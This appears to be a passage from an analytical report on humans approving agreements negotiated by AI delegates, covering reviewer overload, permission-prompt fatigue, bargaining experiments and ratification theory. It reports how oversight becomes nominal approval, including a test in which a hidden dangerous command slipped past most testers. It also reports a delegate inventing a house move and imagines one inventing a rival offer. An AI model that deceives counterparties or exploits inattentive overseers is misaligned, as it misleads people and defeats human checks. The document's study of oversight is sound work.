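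So the figure of 10 bits a second is a poor guide to how well someone can judge a summary. She can read a 200-word summary, which contains about 1,000 bits, in around half a minute. That may be enough if the summary includes the one clause that should worry her, but more time won't help if the clause is missing. Familiarity also helps. Expert typists slow down sharply when they type random characters, because they rely on the predictability of English. Similarly, a buyer who has read the same standard contract fifty times knows what to expect and can go straight to the clauses that differ.

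### Summaries written by AI

If AI-written summaries cut the average review from three minutes to one, capacity rises from ten deals a day to thirty. With twelve deals arriving a day, the average wait is then less than an hour and a half, whereas before the backlog grew without limit. No other measure in this section raises capacity so easily. However, the reviewer now depends on an AI system's summary of the agreement, often written by the same system that made it.

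Omissions are the hardest errors for a head of purchasing to catch, since nothing on the page points to them. In an example from another field, *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes researchers who gave a language model a set of papers to review. The review seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of the papers. The researchers could discover this because they had chosen the papers themselves, whereas a head of purchasing who has seen only the summary has no list to check it against.

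If a firm writes a fixed set of questions (who pays if the price of copper rises, how long the warranty lasts, how either side can leave) and requires each answer to quote the relevant clause, a reviewer will see a blank wherever the agreement doesn't address a question. This works only for risks that someone thought of in advance.

The delegate that negotiated a deal is also a poor choice to describe it, because any misunderstanding that led to a bad clause will probably shape the description too. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue for checking an AI system's success against evidence from outside its own account. The AI company Anthropic gives some support for this in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It found that an automated checker of its coding agent's actions did worse when the checker also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs.

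A second AI system could read the contract afresh, but it may have the same blind spots. Suppose each system misses a given bad clause one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred, but if the second system misses half of what the first missed, both miss it one time in twenty. Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that such overlap is real. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9 per cent of comparisons, against 3.4 per cent for pairs of humans. Some of these shared criticisms may be correct, so the figures do not directly measure shared mistakes.

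People seem to find AI reviews both useful and incomplete. When the AAAI artificial intelligence conference tried them for its 2026 meeting, 53.9 per cent of survey respondents judged them useful, and 49.4 per cent said the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Those respondents could compare the AI review with human ones, but someone who relies on a summary to save time usually has nothing to compare it with.

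### How overload becomes nominal approval

An overloaded reviewer can let agreements wait, refuse those she has no time to read, or approve them unread. Waiting and refusing lose some of the benefit of coordination but bind nobody to a bad agreement. Approving agreements unread avoids delay, and it is tempting because most of them are fine and colleagues are waiting.

It can even be the rational choice. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability exceeds

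π* = θ/(κK).

Here K is the loss from an error that gets through, κ is the rate at which review reduces the remaining risk, and θ is the cost of delaying the rest of the queue by a minute. Suppose an error costs €400 and κ is 0.5 per minute, so each minute of review removes about 39 per cent of the remaining risk. On a quiet day a minute of delay costs €2, and the reviewer examines any draft with more than a 1 per cent chance of an error. On a busy day it costs €20, and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If a draft has a 20 per cent chance of an error, she spends six minutes on it on the quiet day, which lowers that chance to 1 per cent. On the busy day she spends less than a minute and a half, which lowers it to 10 per cent.

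In this model, nobody is tired or careless, but the reviewer must be able to judge risk reliably at first glance. If she bases that judgment on the delegate's own summary, she may pass over the drafts that the delegate has misunderstood.

Real reviewers also get tired. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who face too many requests start to over-trust automated output (*automation bias*), then approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds that asking for more approvals can reduce safety, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. Its results come from applying a model of a tiring reviewer to scored AI actions, with no human participants, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

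### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies already have people approving large amounts of AI-made work. Programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

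The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

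Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds even though their share fell. That was only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Careful reading per person seems to have stayed about the same, and the extra work was approved without comment or received no human review.

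Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. note that these measures miss slow-growing defects. They also describe the company as unusually well suited to AI, and their review figures track only that company over time, with no comparison group.

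For agreements, the study is good evidence that proposals can outgrow the capacity of the people who approve them, and that an organisation under pressure will accept less thorough review to keep its pace. It is weaker evidence of nominal approval, since a reviewer who left no comments may have read the code closely and found nothing to criticise. The finding that quality stayed flat may also not apply to agreements. A software company can run automated tests on a change and quickly reverse it, but the refrigerator maker cannot reverse a signed contract unless the supplier agrees or the contract allows it.

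### How people answer permission prompts

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than colleagues do, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. An agent may ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

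Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. This drop may be partly because testers who got through fifty prompts were faster and less careful from the start.

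An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. Having the testers review the commands it let through would therefore have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

The result calls for caution because Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own checker, and because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not damage anything they owned. A head of purchasing spending her firm's money has more to lose. The experiment also cannot separate automation bias from boredom or from a failure to understand the command, because no group of testers judged the same commands without an AI agent proposing them. It does show that approval can become nominal within a single session, even when the reviewers are professionals and the danger is obvious.

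Other studies support the same conclusion, though each is weaker evidence. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, while 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. This second failure seems closer to what can happen in contract review, where a reader can go through every page and still not ask what happens if the price of copper doubles.

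Poor information is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents causing trouble with files. In 80 of them, users had switched off the approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave users too little information to judge the action. For instance, a prompt might show a script's name but not what the script would delete. Similarly, an agreement summary that mentions only "standard liability terms" leaves out what those terms are.

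Fewer approvals do not always mean less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. They may have shifted their attention to the moments that seemed to need it. Supervising an AI delegate by interrupting it works only until the delegate signs an agreement.

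### Approving a plan instead of each step

Anthropic's other response was to ask for approval less often and have each request cover more. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. In the company's Plan Mode, the agent sets out everything it intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or refuse the whole plan before work begins. Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgement at this level. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished pull request, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

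Users of Claude Code refuse 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. This may be because people pay more attention to plans, but plans may also contain more to disagree with, and refusing one may be a normal way to ask for a revision.

A coding agent can describe most of its steps in advance, but a delegate cannot, because it does not know what a supplier will accept. If the head of purchasing approved a negotiating plan with price limits and left the delegate to sign within it, that plan would be a mandate. To keep ratification, the delegate has to finish negotiating before it presents several contracts as one package.

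Whether a package saves time depends on how alike the contracts are. Twenty unrelated deals at three minutes each take an hour, whether she signs once or twenty times. If all twenty use the same standard form, she might spend two minutes on the shared terms and 15 seconds on the differences in each, or seven minutes in total. That is less than a quarter of her daily half-hour, and she would still see the actual price and delivery date in every contract. She also needs to be able to strike out a single contract. If she can only accept or refuse all twenty, she may accept a bad one to get the other nineteen.

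## What human review does to the terms: the experiments

A head of purchasing who has time to read every contract may still remove a clause that was worth its price or reject a good deal because it looks odd. Her review improves the terms only if the gains from her corrections exceed the losses from her mistakes, and a few recent experiments give some idea of how the two compare.

### Advisor, Coach and Delegate

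Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people bargain in 81 groups of three, with optional help from an AI system. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, so two players could both gain from a swap. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random. The game ended after nine turns, and players whose chips had gained more value received larger bonuses.

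The main measure is *group surplus*, the group's total gain divided by the largest gain any set of trades could have produced. A group that found every worthwhile trade would score 1.

Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could submit, edit or ignore. The Coach commented on a move after the player had drafted it. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not stop it. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model powered all three modes, so any difference between them should come from how people used it.

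The table compares each mode with groups without AI, which scored 0.537 in an earlier experiment with the same game. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the mode had no effect.

| Mode | Group surplus | Change from 0.537 | p-value | p-value corrected for three tests | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 19% |
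| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Advisor | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 | 44% |

Groups with the Delegate gained about 16 per cent more than groups without AI, while the Advisor made almost no difference. Yet more than twice as many players wanted the Advisor again as wanted the Delegate, and 21 per cent wanted no AI. One player liked the Advisor because "I still have full control". Preferring the Advisor was reasonable, since the researchers had deliberately not told players how well the AI bargained.

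Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap in performance to a "human filter". The AI tends to propose larger trades than people do, about 12 or 13 chips compared with 10. In the Advisor and Coach games, people skipped the AI on many turns, made its proposals more cautious, or ignored its comments. Only 30.5 per cent of Coach users changed an offer after hearing the feedback. The Delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged. If this explanation is right, any step at which a person can interfere, including ratification, might reduce the value the parties gain.

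### Testing the human filter

The gains are uncertain. Comparing three modes with one baseline makes it more likely that at least one will appear effective by chance, and after the standard correction for this, even the Delegate's effect is no longer statistically significant. The paper also reports gains for individual players, but these add no new evidence. An average player receives a third of her group's gain, and the individual effect of 0.028 is exactly a third of the group effect of 0.084. The paper's higher estimate of 0.043 is 0.028 divided by the share of players who let the Delegate make at least one proposal.

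The baseline is another weakness. It comes from 72 groups studied by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. The two experiments used the same recruitment criteria, pay and rules, but players were not randomly assigned between them. Practice could also bias the comparison with these earlier groups. In the new experiment, groups averaged 0.556 in their first game and 0.611 in their third. That difference is not significant either, but it is about two-thirds the size of the Delegate's effect. The random order of the games protects only the comparisons between the three modes.

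The estimated effect is also larger than this explanation predicts. In simulated games where AI agents played all three seats, the groups scored 0.595, or 0.058 above the human baseline. In the Delegate games, people handed over only about half of their proposals. If the gain came only from letting AI proposals through unedited, it should be about half of 0.058, or roughly 0.03. The estimate is nearly three times that, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.162, so the true effect could well be 0.03.

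Editing seems to have done little harm. When Advisor users asked for a proposal, they sent it unedited 70.6 per cent of the time. Those who did edit were more likely to shrink the trade than to enlarge it, but the average change was only about half a chip. Players also used the AI for a larger share of their proposals in Advisor games (55 per cent) than in Delegate games (48 per cent).

The accepted trades show where the gap between the two modes is. Joint surplus here is the combined gain of the two people who traded.

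| Accepted trades | Advisor games: number | Advisor games: average joint surplus | Delegate games: number | Delegate games: average joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed with AI | 158 | 3.20 | 160 | 3.29 |
| Proposed by hand | 157 | 2.68 | 186 | 3.11 |

Multiplying the number of trades of each kind by their average value gives a total of about 926 for the Advisor games and 1,105 for the Delegate games. Trades proposed with AI account for 21 of the 179 difference. The other 158, or 88 per cent, comes from trades that people proposed by hand, which were more numerous and more valuable in the Delegate games.

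Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's good offers improved the whole market, including for people who bargained without AI. But in Advisor games, players accepted almost as many AI-assisted offers, of almost the same value, and the offers players made without AI were no better than usual. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have chosen to keep control when the only alternative was to hand the turn to the Delegate. Players who never let the Delegate make a proposal scored an average of 0.218, compared with 0.201 for those who did.

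The two sets of handmade offers may also differ for a simpler reason. In a Delegate game, a player who has spotted a good trade will probably propose it herself instead of leaving the turn to the Delegate. In an Advisor game, she can look at the recommendation before proposing the trade, which then counts as AI-assisted.

The model's slow responses probably hurt the Advisor as well. The model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond, and each proposal had to go out within 60 seconds, so an Advisor user lost more than a sixth of her turn before she could start reading, whereas a Delegate user had nothing left to do. A faster model would remove most of this disadvantage.

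Even a clear result would be limited evidence about ratification, because the Advisor is a different form of control. The Advisor's user can edit an offer before the other side sees it. A ratifier cannot edit a good deal into a mediocre one, but she can lose the whole deal by rejecting it.

Replying to another player's offer was the closest equivalent to ratification in the game, and people mostly relied on their own judgment when they did it. They used AI for little more than a quarter of replies, and less often as the game went on. Coach users kept their first decision to accept or refuse 96 per cent of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite. Players who used the Advisor accepted 40 per cent of offers, compared with 50 per cent for others in the same games. The advice may have made them more selective, or players who were already selective may have been more likely to ask for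 it.

In a direct experiment on ratification, AI delegates would finish a contract, and researchers would then ask a random half of the principals to accept or refuse it. The researchers would have to count the good deals people refused as well as the bad ones.

### What the chips leave out

Joint surplus is the same however the two traders divide it. A trade worth 3 counts as 3 whether each side gains 1.5 or one gains 2.9 and the other 0.1. A person who makes her AI's offer less generous may therefore benefit without raising the group's score, and may lower it if the other side then declines. This concern is realistic because Qian and colleagues found that language models could match people's total gains but tended to concede to win acceptance, while people tended to insist on fair exchanges. They warn that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation.

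The players were also strangers with animal names for pseudonyms and no future dealings with each other, so a cautious one-for-one swap that gave up some profit earned them nothing later. A refrigerator maker negotiates with the same supplier every year, and an even-handed deal now may make the supplier more patient when a payment is late. Zhu and colleagues make much the same point and accept that the human filter may be valuable where trust matters. They also hid the use of AI from the other players, who might have bargained more defensively if they had known.

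As a compromise, they propose but did not test a veto window, in which the delegate's move takes effect after a fixed period unless the user objects.

### A market without sign-off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed human approval of deals. In December 2025 the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for them on the office messaging system without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. Most said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

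One delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste very well but did not know what he had at home. He would almost certainly have caught the mistake if he had seen the deal before it closed.

Asking the principals to approve each deal would have taken little of their time. With a principal on each side, the 186 deals would have required 372 decisions, or between five and six per person. At three minutes per decision, each person would have spent about 16 minutes reading. Nobody collected any goods until the experiment was over, so waiting a day for approval would have done little harm. This market could have kept most of its coordination gain with ordinary ratification.

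Approval would have done much less about the disadvantage of being represented by a weaker model. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

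The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. They saw the results of all the runs side by side, without knowing which model had produced which, and 17 preferred the Opus result while 11 preferred the Haiku result. A ratifier would have had even less information, because she would have seen only one result, and $38 for a broken bike she wanted to get rid of would have looked fine.

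The evidence that people cannot tell good deals from poor ones is not strong. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability. The average fairness score may also hide some deals that were unfair to buyers and others that were unfair to sellers. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the delegates, which probably made them unusually tolerant.

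Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, helps explain where such mistakes come from. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well the delegates understood their tastes. A delegate's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would give 50 per cent.

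According to Anthropic, the delegates traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. Ratification can supply some of that information. A participant who sees the proposed book can say she has already read it. But she can't tell from that one book whether another available book would have suited her better.

### Contracts that lose money

Readers can spot some errors in the terms only if they do the arithmetic. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between AI delegates, with no people involved. The delegates had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. If they failed, both sides earned nothing, so they were instructed to reject any contract with a negative expected profit.

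In the main tests, the weakest of three tiers of models reached contracts that lost money for at least one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. The failures were concentrated in two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, had a rate of 36.2 per cent.

Most of the mistakes came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. Suppose a shop resells a product for $60 and expects to sell about 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Its delegate orders 40 units for $2,300. Selling all 40 would bring in $2,400, for a profit of $100. But demand will fall short of 40 about half the time, and when it is higher, the shop still can't sell more than 40. Expected sales are therefore about 36 units, which would bring in about $2,160, for an expected loss of about $140.

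Of 138 mistakes of this general kind, 109 were buyers paying more than their expected revenue and 29 were sellers accepting less than their costs. The delegates explained these decisions in confident strategic language, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have had little reason to worry. Ordinary software can check the profit on every contract, and Liang and Xu consider this check essential for weak models. A person adds little to it unless she has information that the software lacks, such as that a large customer is about to leave.

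Liang and Xu deliberately left out human sign-off, so they do not measure how many bad contracts a person would catch. Their error rates can still help to show when review is worthwhile. Let b be the share of contracts that are bad, L the loss from a bad one and G the gain from a good one. The reviewer refuses a bad contract with probability d and wrongly refuses a good one with probability f. Leaving aside the cost of her time, review adds value if

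b × d × L > (1 − b) × f × G.

Suppose that a bad contract loses as much as a good one earns (L = G) and that the reviewer catches 80 per cent of bad contracts. If 19.2 per cent of contracts are bad, she can wrongly refuse up to 19 per cent of the good ones before her review does more harm than good. If only 0.6 per cent are bad, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent, though it rises to nearly 5 per cent if a bad contract loses ten times what a good one earns. So as delegates improve, a reviewer who refuses deals too readily does more harm than good, unless the rare bad contracts are very expensive.

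The strongest models made no errors, which is encouraging, but the contracts had only two terms and the prompts supplied the profit formulas.

A contract can also be profitable and still be a poor one. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. In negotiations between the strongest models of different companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 21 per cent of the surplus when it sold to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. All 1,440 of these cross-company negotiations ended in agreement, and only three produced a contract that lost money for either side, so a profit check would have passed all the others.

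The delegates' instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Each prompt stated how much each side would lose from another round of bargaining. When delay would hurt the buyer a lot and the seller little, buyers received 40 per cent of the surplus on average, and when this was reversed, they received 71 per cent. A principal who reads only the finished contract cannot tell that a badly chosen setting in the prompt reduced her share of the surplus.

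### Which errors a ratifier can see

Whether a principal catches an error depends largely on where the evidence is. Sometimes it is in the draft, but often it is in material that nobody has shown her.

| Error | Example | What the principal needs in order to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The deal conflicts with something she knows | A snowboard identical to her own | The draft |
| The terms lose money | An order based on too many expected sales | The draft and a profit calculation |
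| The delegate said something false | An invented house move | A record of the negotiation |
| The price is poor but acceptable | A broken bike sold for $38 | Prices from similar deals |
| A better deal was available | A book she would have preferred | A list of the alternatives |

The invented house move comes from Project Deal, where a delegate was arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog. The delegate apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. The agreement was harmless, and the outing went ahead. But if the refrigerator maker's delegate invented a rival offer to push down the price of compressors, the head of purchasing might sign a contract with excellent terms and discover the lie only when the supplier complained.

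Experience helps a reviewer recognize a poor price, but more time with the draft does not. A head of purchasing who buys compressors every year knows roughly what they should cost. She can also require the delegate to attach quotes from other suppliers, which AI makes easy to collect, although a delegate that chooses the quotes can leave out the best one. Someone selling an unusual possession has much less to compare. In Project Deal, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold the same stone for $35, and its owner would have had trouble finding a similar sale to compare with either price.

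## How a pending approval changes the bargaining

Ratification can change the terms of an agreement before anyone reviews them. If the supplier's delegate expects the head of purchasing to refuse any price above €62, it has a reason to offer €62 from the start. If it doubts that she will sign at all, it may ask for something extra in return for waiting.

### The advantage of tied hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he just claims that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. But if he is buying for a company whose directors authorised exactly $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller must take that price or lose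 the sale. Car salesmen use a milder version of this tactic when they say the manager would never agree to a discount.

A ratifier can shift the price in a negotiation between AI delegates, or prevent a deal. Suppose the seller's delegate would take 40 or more and the buyer's would pay up to 80. If they settle at the midpoint, the price is 60 and each side gains 20. Now suppose the seller's ratifier refuses anything below 55. The acceptable prices then run from 55 to 80, and the midpoint rises to 67.5. If the buyer's ratifier also refuses anything above 50, no price satisfies both ratifiers, and the two sides lose their combined gain of 40.

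| | Buyer's ratifier accepts up to 80 | Buyer's ratifier accepts up to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's ratifier accepts 40 or more | Price 60: seller gains 20, buyer 20 | Price 45: seller gains 5, buyer 35 |
| Seller's ratifier accepts 55 or more | Price 67.5: seller gains 27.5, buyer 12.5 | No deal |

Each company does best when only its own ratifier is strict. If both choose their ratifiers without knowing the other's choice, they may both choose strict ones. In the equilibrium where each chooses at random, with odds that neither could improve on, about a third of negotiations end without a deal.

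The midpoint is only one assumption about where bargaining ends. Nash's solution, the standard one in economics, picks the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If 55 is just the lowest price the seller's ratifier will accept, that price stays at 60, because she would have accepted 60 anyway. It rises to 67.5 only if both sides measure the seller's gain starting from 55, perhaps because the seller could get 55 elsewhere. So a ratifier with moderate demands may not affect the price.

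The other side must also know about the limit and believe it. Schelling's directors are out of reach for months, whereas a head of purchasing who answers within two hours can reconsider when she hears a new offer. Faster approval therefore loses less value to delay but binds the delegate less firmly. A ratifier who approves nearly everything she sees, as users of Anthropic's coding agent do with permission prompts, does not bind the delegate at all. A firm and visible minimum could still be especially useful to a principal whose delegate concedes too readily, as language models tended to in the bargaining experiments.

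### Win-sets and deals that fail at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) developed Schelling's idea by describing treaty talks as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and each must win approval at home at the other. A party's *win-set* is the set of agreements its ratifier would accept. The ratifier can only accept or reject an agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks.

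A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets, the agreements each side would ratify, overlap. Larger win-sets make overlap more likely, but a negotiator whose side is known to accept almost anything is easy to press for concessions. In the talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

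The size of a win-set depends partly on how the ratifier would fare without a deal. AI may shrink win-sets by making alternatives easier to find. If a delegate can find another supplier in ten minutes, the head of purchasing loses little by refusing a draft. She may even refuse a contract she likes in the hope of a better one, which Putnam notes would be rational if the draft lies well inside the other side's win-set. She would hesitate if a second round of talks took another month, but AI delegates can hold one within hours. Fast negotiation could therefore make refusals more common, and she would have to spend more time reviewing new drafts.

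Putnam uses the term *involuntary defection* for cases where a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the ratifier rejects it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. A negotiator's good reputation is less reassuring against involuntary defection than against cheating, because an honest negotiator may still fail to deliver. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure was involuntary. A firm that never meant to buy could have its delegate find out how low a supplier will go, then blame the refusal on a cautious finance director.

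Doubt about ratification can hurt the side that has the ratifier. Suppose the buyer from the earlier example can get the same goods elsewhere for 64, a sure gain of 16, but that offer will lapse while she waits for the seller's ratifier. If the ratifier were certain to approve, she would accept any price below 64. If the ratifier refuses one deal in five, she needs a gain of 20 to justify waiting (0.8 × 20 = 16), so she will pay no more than 60. As Putnam points out, she also has a motive to exaggerate her doubts about ratification.

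The seller therefore wants the buyer to believe that the ratifier will certainly sign at 67.5 and probably refuse 65. Putnam calls such a win-set "kinky". Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter convinced the German chancellor that ending oil price controls immediately was politically impossible but ending them by 1981 was feasible. He sent a leading senator to Bonn to help make the case. An AI delegate could support a similar claim with a record of its ratifier's past decisions, though the other side would then also see the worst terms she had ever accepted.

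### What tests of Schelling's claim have found

Many tests use the European Union, where governments negotiate treaties and parliaments or voters ratify them. The negotiators of the Amsterdam Treaty, which took effect in 1999, started from an ambitious draft and dropped about half its issues. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, identified the parties whose votes were decisive in the fifteen member states' parliaments, and found that the need for their approval helped explain the final treaty. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the EU's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the institutions that constrain its negotiators.

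The claim looks weaker beside a simpler explanation. *Nash versus Schelling* (Bailer and Schneider 2006) compares models of EU bargaining that include domestic constraints with Nash's solution, which leaves them out. The models with constraints did not predict outcomes much better. The most accurate of them combined institutional and ideological constraints, while those based on ideology alone or on threats predicted poorly. In one case, Belgium and France, under pressure from their chocolate makers, delayed a directive on vegetable fat in chocolate for years, but the final directive still allowed the fat.

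The advantage seems to vary between negotiations. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, argue that a planned referendum helps a negotiator only under certain conditions, such as when the government announces it and what other approvals the treaty needs. If parliament and voters already favour the treaty, the referendum may change nothing. Ten member states planned referendums on the EU's constitutional treaty, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, and it never took effect.

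Two theoretical studies come closer to the situation of AI delegates, where both sides may have ratifiers and the delegates may not know how strict those ratifiers are. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, observed that formal models had generally constrained only one side, and analysed a case where both are constrained. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, studies negotiators whose attempts to commit themselves may fail. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a general form of Nash's bargaining solution. A ratifier who would probably give way under pressure should therefore have little influence on the price.

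A strict ratifier sometimes improves the terms, but a principal can't count on it. The evidence may also overstate the effect for companies. Anyone can look up how many votes a treaty needs, but a supplier usually can't check what the refrigerator maker's finance director would refuse.

### The free option

A party that can still refuse while the other side's offer stands holds a *free option*. Suppose the supplier holds its price for a day while the head of purchasing decides. If the market price falls, she can refuse and buy elsewhere for less, and if it rises, she can sign at the old price. The supplier bears the loss in both cases and receives nothing for it.

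The option is worth roughly

0.4 × σ × √t

as a share of the deal's value. Here σ is the daily volatility, meaning the standard deviation of one day's price change, and t is the waiting time in days. The 0.4 comes from the normal distribution. About half the time, the price moves in her favour, by 0.8 standard deviations on average. The rest of the time she refuses and loses nothing, so the average over all cases is 0.4. The table assumes a daily volatility of 2 per cent.

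| Time to decide | Value of the option | On a deal worth €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.003% | €27 |
| 2 hours | 0.23% | €2,300 |
| 1 day | 0.8% | €8,000 |
| 2 days | 1.1% | €11,300 |

A supplier that expects buyers to use this option will raise its price to cover the cost. That cost grows with the square root of the approval time, so the firm must decide four times as fast to halve it.

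These figures apply to a buyer who watches the market and could get the same thing elsewhere at the same price. Many deals are worth more to both sides than their best alternatives. If a contract is worth 4 per cent more to the buyer than her best alternative, the price must fall by two standard deviations in a day before she has a reason to refuse, and the option to refuse is worth only about 0.02 per cent. It is worth even less to a buyer who hasn't checked the market price. The cost of the option is therefore serious for shares, currencies and raw materials, but usually small for a contract that is worth much more to both companies than their alternatives.

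If both sides can refuse, a large price movement in either direction gives one of them a reason to leave. When each gains 2 per cent compared with going elsewhere, the deal survives a day's wait only about two times in three. House sales in England have the same problem, because either side can usually withdraw until they exchange contracts. A seller can drop an agreed buyer for a higher offer, and a buyer can demand a lower price at the last minute.

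The parties can reduce the option's value without removing human approval. The supplier could charge a fee for holding the offer open. Or the two companies could link the contract price to the price of copper, so that the head of purchasing gains nothing by waiting to see how copper moves. She could still refuse the deal for other reasons, such as disliking the warranty.

### Last look in currency trading

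Currency dealers use a very short free option called *last look*. After a dealer quotes a price electronically and a client asks to trade at it, the dealer can still accept or reject the request. Dealers defend the practice by saying that they show the same quote on many platforms, and faster traders could otherwise trade on all the quotes before the dealer could update them.

The last-look window often lasts only milliseconds. At a daily volatility of 0.5 per cent, being able to wait a tenth of a second before accepting or rejecting a $1 million trade is worth about $2 to a bank. For a bank that trades $10 billion a day, that adds up to more than $20,000 daily. In 2015 New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million over its use of last look. The bank's system had rejected trades that became unprofitable for it during the wait, and staff had given clients vague or misleading explanations.

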